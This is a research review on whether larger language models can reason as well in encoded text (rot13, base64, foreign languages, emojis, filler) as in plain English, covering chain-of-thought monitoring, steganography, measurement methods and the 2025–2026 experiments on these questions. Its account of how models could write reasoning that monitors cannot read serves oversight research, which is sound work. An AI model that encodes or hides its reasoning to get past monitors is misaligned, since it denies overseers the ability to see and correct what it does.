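# Forecasting how reasoning in encoded text improves with model scale

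## What is reasoning in encoded text, and why might it improve with scale?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. By default the chain of thought is in readable English, so developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs works far worse than monitoring its chain of thought.

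A model can also write its reasoning steps in a cipher, in Finnish, or with every word spelled backwards. This is called encoded reasoning, as opposed to plain-text reasoning in ordinary English. The forecasting problem is whether and when larger models, trained on more text, will reach parity, meaning that they score as well with encoded reasoning as with plain-text reasoning on the same tasks.

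### How a model turns text into steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of words, or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model's computation depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Leading models have billions to trillions of them, according to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* Training runs the model over a very large body of text, the training data, and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation, used in *Scaling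 Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why writing steps down helps such a system, based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information about each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result that forms in a high layer cannot travel back down to a lower one. Once the remaining layers have run, the model can work on that result further only by writing it out as a token and reading the token back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

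Korbak and colleagues also observe that people can by default understand a model's written reasoning, because training on human text gives the model a strong tendency to use words the way humans do. Encoded reasoning still serves as working memory, but it no longer looks like ordinary English.

### Two encodings by hand

Rot13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. For example, "seven" becomes "frira", because *s* becomes *f*, *e* becomes *r*, *v* becomes *i*, and *n* becomes *a*. Since 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, applying rot13 again decodes the text.

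Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left after five break from three rows of four. In plain text it might write "three times four is twelve, minus five is seven". In rot13 the same chain of thought is "guerr gvzrf sbhe vf gjryir, zvahf svir vf frira". Rot13 doesn't change digits, so a model that wrote "12" instead of "twelve" would leave its arithmetic unencoded. Anyone testing encoded reasoning on mathematics has to account for this.

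Base64 takes more work. It is a way of writing arbitrary computer data with 64 printable characters, which Josefsson (2006), in *Base-N Encodings*, set out as an internet standard. A computer stores each ordinary letter as a number of eight binary digits, or bits. The word "Man" is 77, 97 and 110, or in bits:

01001101 01100001 01101110

Base64 takes the same 24 bits and cuts them into groups of six:

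010011 010110 000101 101110

The four six-bit groups are 19, 22, 5 and 46 in decimal. The base64 alphabet lists the capital letters (0 to 25), then the lowercase letters (26 to 51), the digits and two symbols, so the four numbers correspond to "TWFu", the encoding of "Man".

Because of this regrouping, a letter has no fixed counterpart in base64, whereas rot13 turns every *n* into an *a*. In base64, "nnn" becomes "bm5u", four different characters for three identical letters, because each *n* is split at a different point. The text also grows by a third. Rot13 keeps the number of letters the same but still takes more tokens, because the vocabulary has single entries for common English words and few for their enciphered forms. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, had this problem when they converted a model's reasoning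 to rot13 and had to truncate the lengthened texts.

### Kinds of encoding, and some neighbours

Encodings differ in what they alter. The table shows one line of reasoning, "twelve minus five is seven", in four of them.

| Kind | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher or character code | the letters | gjryir zvahf svir vf frira |
| Natural language | words and grammar | zwölf minus fünf ist sieben |
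| Unusual format | order or layout | neves si evif sunim evlewt |
| Compressed wording | length | 12, −5, so 7 |

The categories of encoded text are not sharply defined. Base64 is not strictly a cipher, since it has no secret key and anyone who recognises it can decode it. Compressed wording can be hard to distinguish from ordinary note-taking, and a single chain of thought may mix several kinds of encoding.

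Usage also varies. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* reserves "encoded reasoning" for cases where a monitor cannot decode the text or cannot detect the extra information in it, and classifies compression, mixed languages, jargon and invented languages as linguistic drift. A wider definition is more useful for forecasting ability, because a model's skill at reasoning in rot13 does not depend on whether the monitor knows rot13. This definition includes any cipher, foreign language or odd format, whether or not a reader can decode it.

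Encoded reasoning is easy to confuse with answering directly, without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, answering directly, can solve half the time tasks that take a person about three minutes. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the newer GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. So a correct answer after a page of rot13 is little evidence by itself that the rot13 helped, since the model might have found the answer without it. Any sound measure, including parity, has to use tasks where written steps help.

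Reasoning can also take place in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) surveys methods for carrying out whole chains of reasoning in this latent form, without words. One token from a typical vocabulary carries about 17 bits, while a single set of activations in a large model can hold more than ten thousand times as many. Latent reasoning also leaves no text behind, whereas an encoded chain of thought is still a string of tokens that someone can store and try to decipher.

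Finally, steganography hides a message inside text that looks innocent. A steganographic chain of thought might read as an ordinary paragraph about eggs while its choice of synonyms encodes a different message. The model has to write plausible cover text and encode the hidden message at the same time. Rot13 has no cover text, so anyone can see that the text is odd.

### Decoding, reasoning and doing so unprompted

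People who discuss encoded reasoning often run together three abilities or habits that can come apart.

To test whether a model can decode the text, someone gives it "frira" and asks for the English. This is translation, and a model can do it one word at a time.

To reason in an encoding, the model has to write each step in encoded form, accurately enough to use later, while also working on the problem. This can be harder than reading encoded text, just as many people who can read a French newspaper would struggle to do algebra aloud in French.

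*Does the model do so unprompted?* A model might be perfectly able to reason in base64 and never do it unless someone asks.

Fang and Marks provide evidence on the second question. They asked four openly available models (Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models) to reason in rot13. Some versions of the prompt included a letter table and a worked example. None of the four models produced legible rot13 reasoning, even for "What is the capital of Hawaii?". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, handled the same prompts correctly. All five models are now well behind the best systems.

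A model's failure to reason in a cipher when told to is only weak evidence that it can't, though. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reports that training models to reason at length often makes them worse at following instructions, so a model may slip back into English for reasons largely unrelated to its skill at ciphers. Fang and Marks then showed that a model could gain the ability through training. They collected reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter model, converted it mechanically to rot13, and trained the model further on about 85,500 such examples, which took about 25 hours on five processors. They then posed 50 questions that each take two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model's enciphered reasoning named the right person 73.5% of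 the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

Oddly, the state was correct more often than the person on whom it depends. The model may have garbled unusual names in rot13, or done some of the reasoning outside the written steps. The questions are also easy enough that a model of this size might answer many of them directly, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can *write* sensible steps in rot13 than that it used those steps to reach its answers. Fang and Marks found the English word in the model's later middle layers just before it wrote the enciphered one. It looks as if the model reasons in English and then enciphers the words as it writes them. They caution that their light training on translated text may have favoured this solution.

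There is less evidence on the third question. Fang and Marks mention reports that GPT-5 used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason. Korbak and colleagues worry about reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct final answers regardless of how it reached them. This training does not directly reward legibility, and in earlier experiments models drifted away from readable English under it. A private language of that kind could be much harder to map onto English than rot13. A forecast of how well models reason in known encodings is therefore weak evidence about whether they will adopt one on their own.

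### Why scale might help

The case for expecting improvement starts from scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's loss and the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established them for language models, over trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. In the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes,

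L(X) = L∞ + a·X^(−α)

where X is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and α sets how fast returns come. For language models α tends to be small. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The power law in parameters holds when data is not the bottleneck and vice versa, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes, and its exact form may partly reflect how researchers fit the curves.

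A scaling law describes performance averaged over all text, and rot13 is a tiny part of that text. There are two arguments for why reasoning in rot13 might still improve with scale. The first is that larger training sets contain more rot13. If one training token in ten million is rot13, a trillion tokens contain 100,000 of them and ten trillion contain a million. The second is that larger models may learn rarer skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that power laws arise because text requires many separate skills, some much more often than others. If so, models learn the common skills first and the rare ones as they grow, and fluency in a cipher would be one of the rare ones.

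The other argument is that larger models have spare capacity. A model with too few parameters for its data is capacity-limited. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, giving such a model more data mostly repeats information it cannot fully represent. Learning common patterns reduces loss the most, so a small model presumably uses its parameters for those, while a larger one has room left for less common patterns such as base64.

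A weakness of the exposure explanation is that a model could train on a huge amount of rot13 or base64 without ever seeing an argument written in either. People have used rot13 mostly to hide punchlines, spoilers and puzzle answers, and most base64 on the web encodes images and other files.

### Why the gap might stay

The more serious doubt is that plain-text reasoning improves too. Parity depends on the gap between the two, and a rising score in rot13 does not show whether that gap is narrowing. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Ma et al., 2026) makes this point about language models and specialised machine-learning models, arguing that evidence that scaling improves performance is not enough to show that it closes a gap, which needs separate evidence.

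Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a way to test the second claim. They divide the error on one kind of text by the error on a baseline and track the ratio as compute F grows:

G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the other text's. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative, persists if it is zero, and widens if it is positive, even while both errors fall.

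Across 255 small models, some performance gaps shrank with scale, some stayed about level, and some grew. On exam questions, the gaps between academic subjects shrank. With one training set, loss on the humanities started 29% worse than on science and technology and ended within 5%. Among regional varieties of English, the gap relative to US English shrank a little for Canada, stayed about level for Singapore, and grew for Sri Lanka and Nigeria. The slopes of these regional trends correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country (0.82 to 0.84).

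If encodings behave like dialects, performance on rare encodings would probably fall further behind as compute grows, as it did for the least common text. Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Larger models shifted the gaps, while more data at a fixed size left them almost unchanged. This suggests that spare capacity matters more than exposure, although the fixed-size model had only 40 million parameters and may have been too small to learn rare patterns however much data it received. The comparison between dialects and encodings is loose, because Nigerian English is much closer to US English than base64 is, and the dialect results measure text prediction, not reasoning.

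Moving from loss to reasoning scores adds further uncertainty. *Universal scaling law* (2026) lists several studies that extend scaling laws to task accuracy, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. The "gap" between plain and encoded text can also be measured in more than one way. Suppose errors fall from 20% to 10% in plain text and from 60% to 30% in rot13. The difference halves, from 40 points to 20, but the rot13 error rate is still three times the plain-text rate.

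## How is encoded reasoning measured, and what counts as parity?

The difference or ratio between rot13 errors and plain-text errors does not account for what the model could have done without written steps. A sound test therefore gives the same model the same questions under four conditions: direct answer, plain-text reasoning, encoded reasoning and filler tokens. Filler tokens are irrelevant tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, that replace the reasoning and match the encoded chain in length.

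The filler condition is the only one of the four that controls for the extra computation a chain's tokens provide. The model makes a pass through its layers for every token, whatever the token means, and may do useful work in those passes. A chain of rot13 could therefore help even if its content were worthless.

### Normalised uplift

Normalised uplift is the share of the gain from plain-text reasoning that encoded reasoning keeps:

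U = (encoded − direct) / (plain − direct)

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right when it answers directly, 90% with plain-text reasoning and 60% with reasoning in rot13. Plain text adds 50 points and rot13 adds 20, so U = 20/50 = 0.4. U is 0 when encoded reasoning gives the same accuracy as answering directly, and 1 when it gives the same accuracy as plain-text reasoning. U can also fall below 0 if enciphering makes the model miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

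Some real values of U can be calculated from older results. Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tried 31 prompts that changed the length or style of a model's reasoning in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* The table gives scores on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with U in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Plain | Numbers or equations only | Improper grammar | Chinese |
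|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 81% | 79% (0.95) | 79% (0.95) | 75% (0.85) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 81% | 77% (0.88) | 77% (0.88) | 76% (0.85) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 74% | 63% (0.65) | 68% (0.81) | 74% (1.00) |

These 2024 models kept most of the gain under all of these instructions. But the instructions are mild, since equations are a normal way to do mathematics. The models also did not always follow the prompts exactly.

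U inherits sampling error from three scores, and a small denominator magnifies it. If D, P and E are the direct, plain and encoded scores, the standard error for independent samples is roughly

SE(U) ≈ √(s_E² + U²·s_P² + (1 − U)²·s_D²) / (P − D)

where each s is the standard error of one score, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. With 500 questions per condition and scores of 40%, 90% and 60%, SE(U) is about 0.05, and a 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.5.

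If the direct score is instead 80%, with rot13 at 84% and plain text still at 90%, U is again 0.4. But the denominator shrinks from 50 points to 10, and the standard error grows to 0.20. The interval now runs from about 0 to 0.8, so reasoning in rot13 might give no benefit or most of the benefit of reasoning in plain text. Restoring the earlier precision would take about 7,600 questions per condition.

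### Parity as an equivalence test

No finite test can show that two scores are exactly equal. Failing to find a difference is also poor evidence that there is none, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. Parity therefore has to be defined as a difference smaller than a chosen margin.

In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin in advance, say 5 points, and calculates a 90% interval for the plain score minus the encoded score. The tester declares parity only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. For example, GPT-4o scored 81% in plain text and 79% in numbers. With 500 questions each, the difference is not statistically significant, but the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +6, so the scores do not establish parity either. With 1,000 questions each and the same scores, the upper end would drop just below 5 and the model would pass.

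That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, which ignores useful information if the questions are the same. Suppose the two conditions gave different results on only 50 of the 500 questions, with 30 answered correctly only in plain text and 20 only in numbers. Comparing the answers question by question would narrow the interval to about −0.3 to 4.3, and 500 questions would be enough.

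A model can also meet a margin set in points without doing any encoded reasoning. If it scores 88% when answering directly and 90% when reasoning in plain text, it can write gibberish, give the answer it would have given anyway, and still fall within a 5-point margin. Meeting that margin requires a U of at least 0.9 when the gap between the direct and plain-text scores is 50 points, but only 0.5 when the gap is 10 points. A claim of parity is therefore weak evidence of encoded reasoning unless the gap is many times the margin.

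### How the measurement can go wrong

Leakage is probably the worst problem. A model told to reason in rot13 may write a few enciphered words and then reason in English, which pushes U towards 1.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked models to write out a count as filler and then answer, with no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 still wrote explicit reasoning in about 60% of its outputs, and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. Discarding those outputs biased the scores upward, because the models tended to break the rule on harder problems. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 67% on the remaining outputs. It scored 57% to 58% when Baherwani and colleagues used prefilling, which means they started its reply with "Answer:" to leave it no room to reason. The developers of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow prefilling, so it is harder to measure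 how well those models answer without explicit reasoning.

If a model writes "gjryie" for "gjryir" (twelve), the slip may be harmless, or it may corrupt a number that the model needs later. The score should include failures caused by encoding errors, since writing accurately is part of reasoning in a cipher. But the final answer should be in plain text, so that a model that solves the problem doesn't lose credit for garbling the last word.

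Refusals lower U but may have nothing to do with how well a model reasons. A model may decline to write strange text because the request resembles an attempt to get around safety rules. Dropping refusals can bias the sample, just as dropping leaked outputs does, so a tester should publish the refusal rate and compare conditions on the questions that the model attempted in every condition.

Token budgets matter because accuracy depends heavily on length. Lee and colleagues found that most questions have a token threshold above which a model gets the answer right and below which it gets it wrong, largely regardless of style. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one competition problem, the threshold was about 53 tokens. Such thresholds correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong in roughly 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. If rot13 and plain-text reasoning share a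 tight limit, the rot13 chain is cut off first because it is longer. It is fairer to set the limit so high that neither chain reaches it and to publish both lengths.

If a model can solve nearly all of a test without written steps, the test is saturated and the denominator of U is close to zero. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on several well-known sets of competition problems when answering directly. It did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers. Memorisation cannot explain GPT-5.5's score of 99.8% on the randomly generated arithmetic that Baherwani and colleagues used, although some hidden selection is possible without prefilling. Models keep getting better at answering directly, so a question set that suits one generation may be useless for the next.

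Finally, a low score may only show that the tester did a poor job of drawing out the ability. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 0% of four-digit multiplications right directly when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 90.6% when it contained ten. Using 0% as the direct score would have made almost any written steps appear to help. The server also affected the score, since the same model with the same ten examples got 99.3% through a commercial host. For encoded reasoning, the tester may have to train the model, as Fang and Marks did for rot13. U then measures what the model can learn to do, which may be well above what it can do from a prompt alone.

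### The ARENA project

In the evidence reviewed here, the closest experiment to this design is a one-week capstone project from 2026 at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The participants gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 questions from MorehopQA, which require chaining several facts, and arithmetic problems that Greenblatt generated. They told the models to reason in rhyme, in short words, in a small vocabulary or, on MorehopQA only, in numbers alone. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the rhymes. The participants scaled the results so that each model's direct score was 0% and its unconstrained score was 100%. This scale is U written as a percentage.

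To deal with leakage, they deleted any text that broke the rule and then counted correct answers. Marking every rule-breaking answer wrong would have penalised reasoning that mostly followed the rule. But deletion leaves the model with a broken text unlike anything it would normally continue, which probably lowers U by an unknown amount.

Both models did better with constrained reasoning than with direct answers, except in the numbers-only condition, where constrained reasoning appeared to be no better. In that condition the models often gave an intermediate number as the final answer, so part of the failure may be a formatting problem. The two models also differed in how well they performed under the constraints, and the participants could not explain why.

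The numbers-only result is very different from GPT-4o's U of 0.95 under a similar instruction, most likely because the tasks differ. A model can write the steps of an algebra problem in numbers, but not the name of a film director whose birthplace it has to find next. U depends on both the encoding and the questions, so a value measured on mathematics isn't a reliable guide to general knowledge.

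In a second experiment, the participants prevented leakage entirely by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the model picked each token. The leading companies do not give the access this requires, so the participants used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They told it to reason only in emojis on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Blocking all other tokens made almost no difference to its score, so its occasional lapses into words did not account for its performance. Emoji reasoning also beat direct answers, at least before the participants removed responses that they could not separate into reasoning and answer.

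In a few transcripts the emojis corresponded to the problem, but the participants found little sign that the model was translating its reasoning into emojis and then using them. Their best guess was that nearly any string of tokens provides useful computation, but obeying the constraint uses up some of it. They also allowed that an instruction to reason might improve answers by itself.

The project lasted only a week, and its two commercial models are now well behind the best. Three of the four constraints in the first experiment, such as rhyming, leave the reasoning in readable English, so they are very different from an encoding like base64. More importantly for the participants' own explanation, they left a comparison with filler of equal length for future work. Without it, we cannot tell from their results how much the models benefited from the content of what they wrote and how much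 from writing anything at all.

### How much is merely extra computation?

Early tests of filler found no benefit. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than without.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can use meaningless tokens to solve a problem it otherwise fails. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots before the answer and failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts, so that a separate part could be computed at each dot.

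The split matters because the model processes filler dots in parallel, and the dots, unlike written steps, cannot carry a result from a high layer back to a lower one. A transformer with filler can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while enough written steps can let it solve problems outside that class. Filler should therefore help least on problems where each step depends on the one before.

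More recent models use filler without special training. Greenblatt gave models ten solved examples, then had them answer either immediately or after filler. The filler was either a count (to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic) or several repetitions of the problem.

| Model and problems | Direct | Counting | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, easy competition mathematics | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
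| Opus 4.5, generated arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2, easy competition mathematics | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.2, generated arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The competition set has 907 problems, and in a question-by-question comparison, chance alone would produce Opus 4.5's gain from counting less than once in a million tries. A commenter suggested that the gain might come from the prompt's wording, which described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this by keeping the description but leaving out the filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, barely above its direct score. It scored 51.1% with the numbers included but described as "distractor tokens".

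With up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems. Replacing the encoded score with the filler score in the formula for U gives (51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2), or about 0.13. A rot13 chain with a U of 0.13 on these problems would therefore have helped no more than counting did. If the chain had a U of 0.4, and the benefits of extra computation and encoded reasoning add up, about a third of its benefit would come from extra computation.

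Counting hardly helped GPT-5.2 on the arithmetic set that the ARENA participants borrowed, so extra computation is a less convincing explanation for its ARENA results than for those of Opus 4.5. But repeating the problem raised GPT-5.2's score by 8 points, and constrained reasoning often restates the problem, so repetition may explain part of its results.

Supplied filler might work differently from tokens that a model writes itself. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* by giving short chains of equations to Kimi K2.5, a large open model. Its score rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots first, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25 instead. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the format.

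Brauer and colleagues also looked inside two other open models during the filler. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was detectable in its activations early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. In the problems it got wrong, both numbers were usually detectable but the sum was not. So at least some of the benefit comes from the model working on the question during the filler.

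Not all of the gain from filler comes from using it to work on the question. When Qwen3-235B did multiplications without worked examples, filler raised its score from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler from receiving any information about the question, and the score was still 60.7%.

Results can also depend on the choice of filler. In Greenblatt's tests, filler that counted cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Lists of animals or fruit reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication scores from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A tester who tried only one kind of filler could easily conclude that extra computation doesn't help, and so attribute too much of the model's performance to the encoded reasoning.

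Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, argue that length itself is not what makes written reasoning help. They gave six models concise worked reasoning, either as it stood or padded with fluent but irrelevant prose. Padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, while genuine reasoning of similar length beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points. They also compared longer and shorter solutions that the same model had written following the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models from a range of developers, the longer solutions were about half a point less accurate on a standard mathematics benchmark.

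Lee and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their thresholds, that length matters far more than composition. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because prompts that shorten reasoning probably remove steps as well as words, and Lee and colleagues expected blank space to do worse than real reasoning. Wang and Reid don't contradict Greenblatt either, since they added padding to existing reasoning, while he added filler where there was no written reasoning.

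Most of the benefit of a good plain-text chain therefore comes from its content. For encoded chains, the share that comes from content depends on the task and on how well the model handles the encoding. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the chains of equations from 31% to 61%. If plain-text reasoning would bring that score close to 100%, filler alone would give a U of about 0.43, more than three times its value for Opus 4.5 on competition problems. A rot13 chain with a U of 0.4 would be fairly good evidence that Opus 4.5 was using the chain's content on the competition problems, but almost no evidence that DeepSeek V3 was doing so on the equations.

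## What makes an unfamiliar encoding harder to reason in?

An encoding can make reasoning harder in four ways. It can break words into more tokens, occupy layers the model would otherwise use to work on the problem, introduce errors that accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, and require the model to map its internal concepts to unfamiliar words. Researchers have measured the extra tokens and have observed models decoding text in their earlier layers, but so far it is only an inference that this decoding leaves too few layers for reasoning. The standard calculation of how errors accumulate is mathematically correct, but its assumptions don't hold for real models.

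### More tokens for the same words

Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text until the vocabulary is full. As a result, "would" gets its own vocabulary entry, while its rot13 form, "jbhyq", is almost certainly split into smaller pieces.

The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for one sentence, "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please", and its translations:

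| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Mandarin | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| French | 19 | 15 | 20 |
| Japanese | 28 | 17 | 22 |
| Russian | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Arabic | 34 | 19 | 32 |

GPT-5's tokenizer has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's, and splits Russian text into half as many tokens. A new vocabulary can therefore suddenly reduce the number of tokens in a text, even if the model gets no bigger. Developers have a commercial reason to make this change for Russian but not for rot13.

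*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4's tokenizer, text in a Caesar cipher took on average 2.48 times as many tokens as plain text, and Morse code took 6.9 times as many. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, as rot13 does. At the Caesar ratio, the train sentence in rot13, "V jbhyq yvxr gb ohl n genva gvpxrg gb Gbxlb, cyrnfr", would take about 32 tokens, close to the count for Arabic.

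These ratios don't carry over neatly to other models. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) compared ten tokenizers in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* and found that characters per token differed by up to a factor of two for emojis and for digits. They also found no significant correlation between a language's share of web text and its characters per token, which is a little surprising given how the merging works. However, characters are a poor unit for comparing languages, since one Chinese character can carry as much meaning as several letters.

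Extra tokens make a chain slower and more expensive, and the fragments themselves can also make text harder for a model to use. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by leaving the English text of 20 benchmarks unchanged and altering only how it was split, so that "cat" might become "c" and "at", or three single letters. The more accurate models kept more of their normal performance. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% with random splits and 90.8% with single letters, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

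Breaking text into fragments can even help a model. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left, Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into single letters also improved its letter counting. Rot13 replaces each letter separately, so fragmentation might make the conversion itself easier, though nobody in this study tested that.

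Models tolerate unusual token splits less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most from random splits, with an average drop in performance of 23.7%, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell most in languages that the tokenizer already broke into many pieces. Unfamiliar text and unfamiliar splits therefore seem to make each other worse, which would make ciphers harder to reason in because they combine the two. Light further training on varied splits reduced the loss, and training on English alone helped in other languages too.

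Both experiments tested reading, since the models received oddly split questions and replied in normal tokens. Zheng and colleagues also gave oddly split text to base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and just continue the text they receive. These models seemed to treat the splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction-trained models avoided this because their reply is a separate turn in the conversation. A model reasoning in rot13 has no such break because it must continue its own encoded text. The reading results therefore probably understate the difficulty of writing, though this is an inference.

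Token count alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, since some models handled Morse well even though its encodings are very long. Morse is common in training data, and each letter always has the same pattern of dots and dashes. Base64 is less regular. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0" at the start of a text, but after one space the encoded text is "IGNhdA" and after two it is "ICBjYXQ". A model has to learn roughly three spellings of every word and keep track of which one applies.

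### Fewer layers for the problem itself

A model writing the next token of an encoded chain has to decode the earlier steps, work out what comes next, and encode it, all in one pass through its layers. If the model has L layers, and decoding takes r and encoding takes w, then L − r − w are left for working out the step itself. This is a simplification, since real models can do several things in the same layer.

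Losing layers matters because each layer lets the tokens exchange information only once. A question that needs k look-ups in a row, each depending on the last, usually needs at least k layers, according to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026). Experiments in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) support this. Interfering with the result of the second look-up inside a trained model had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and the effects for later look-ups appeared in later layers. The paper also proves that, for a model of fixed width and precision with a restriction on how it directs its attention, the number of layers must grow in proportion to k in the worst case.

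The worst case of one layer per look-up doesn't always apply. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier construction for one such task that needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k look-ups, or five layers for eight. It joins links of the chain in parallel, so the number of look-ups covered can double at each layer. Losing a few layers could therefore remove most of the look-ups a model can chain on such a task, whereas losing three layers removes only three look-ups if they run strictly one per layer.

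*CryptoX* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models decode first and solve afterwards. The study encoded some of the words in multiple-choice questions, using Morse-like codes or shuffled emojis, and put the code table in the prompt. It then applied the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at each layer into the vocabulary tokens they most resemble. The decoded words peaked in earlier layers than the answer did.

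With five words encoded, Llama-3.1-8B's score also fell, from 66.3% to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 77.1% to 51.2%. The better models generally scored higher when Shi and colleagues split decoding and answering into separate turns, as one would expect if the two tasks compete for layers.

But a model that is just bad at decoding would also lose points, and it would also do better with two turns. Shi and colleagues also encoded the questions, not the model's reasoning. The evidence reviewed here doesn't include a cleaner test, which would give models of equal size different numbers of layers and check whether the deeper ones lose less when they reason in a cipher.

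If layers are scarce, a model can compensate by taking smaller steps. Each token it writes gives it another full pass through its layers, and an enciphered word takes two or three tokens where the English word takes one. Once the model has settled on a word, it may have some capacity free to work on the next step while it finishes the spelling. The filler experiments make this plausible, because they show models doing useful work while writing irrelevant text. However, smaller steps make the chain longer, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

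### Slips over a long chain

Suppose a model writes each token correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent. A chain of n tokens is then error-free with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per token, 13% of 200-token chains are error-free, compared with 82% at 99.9% accuracy.

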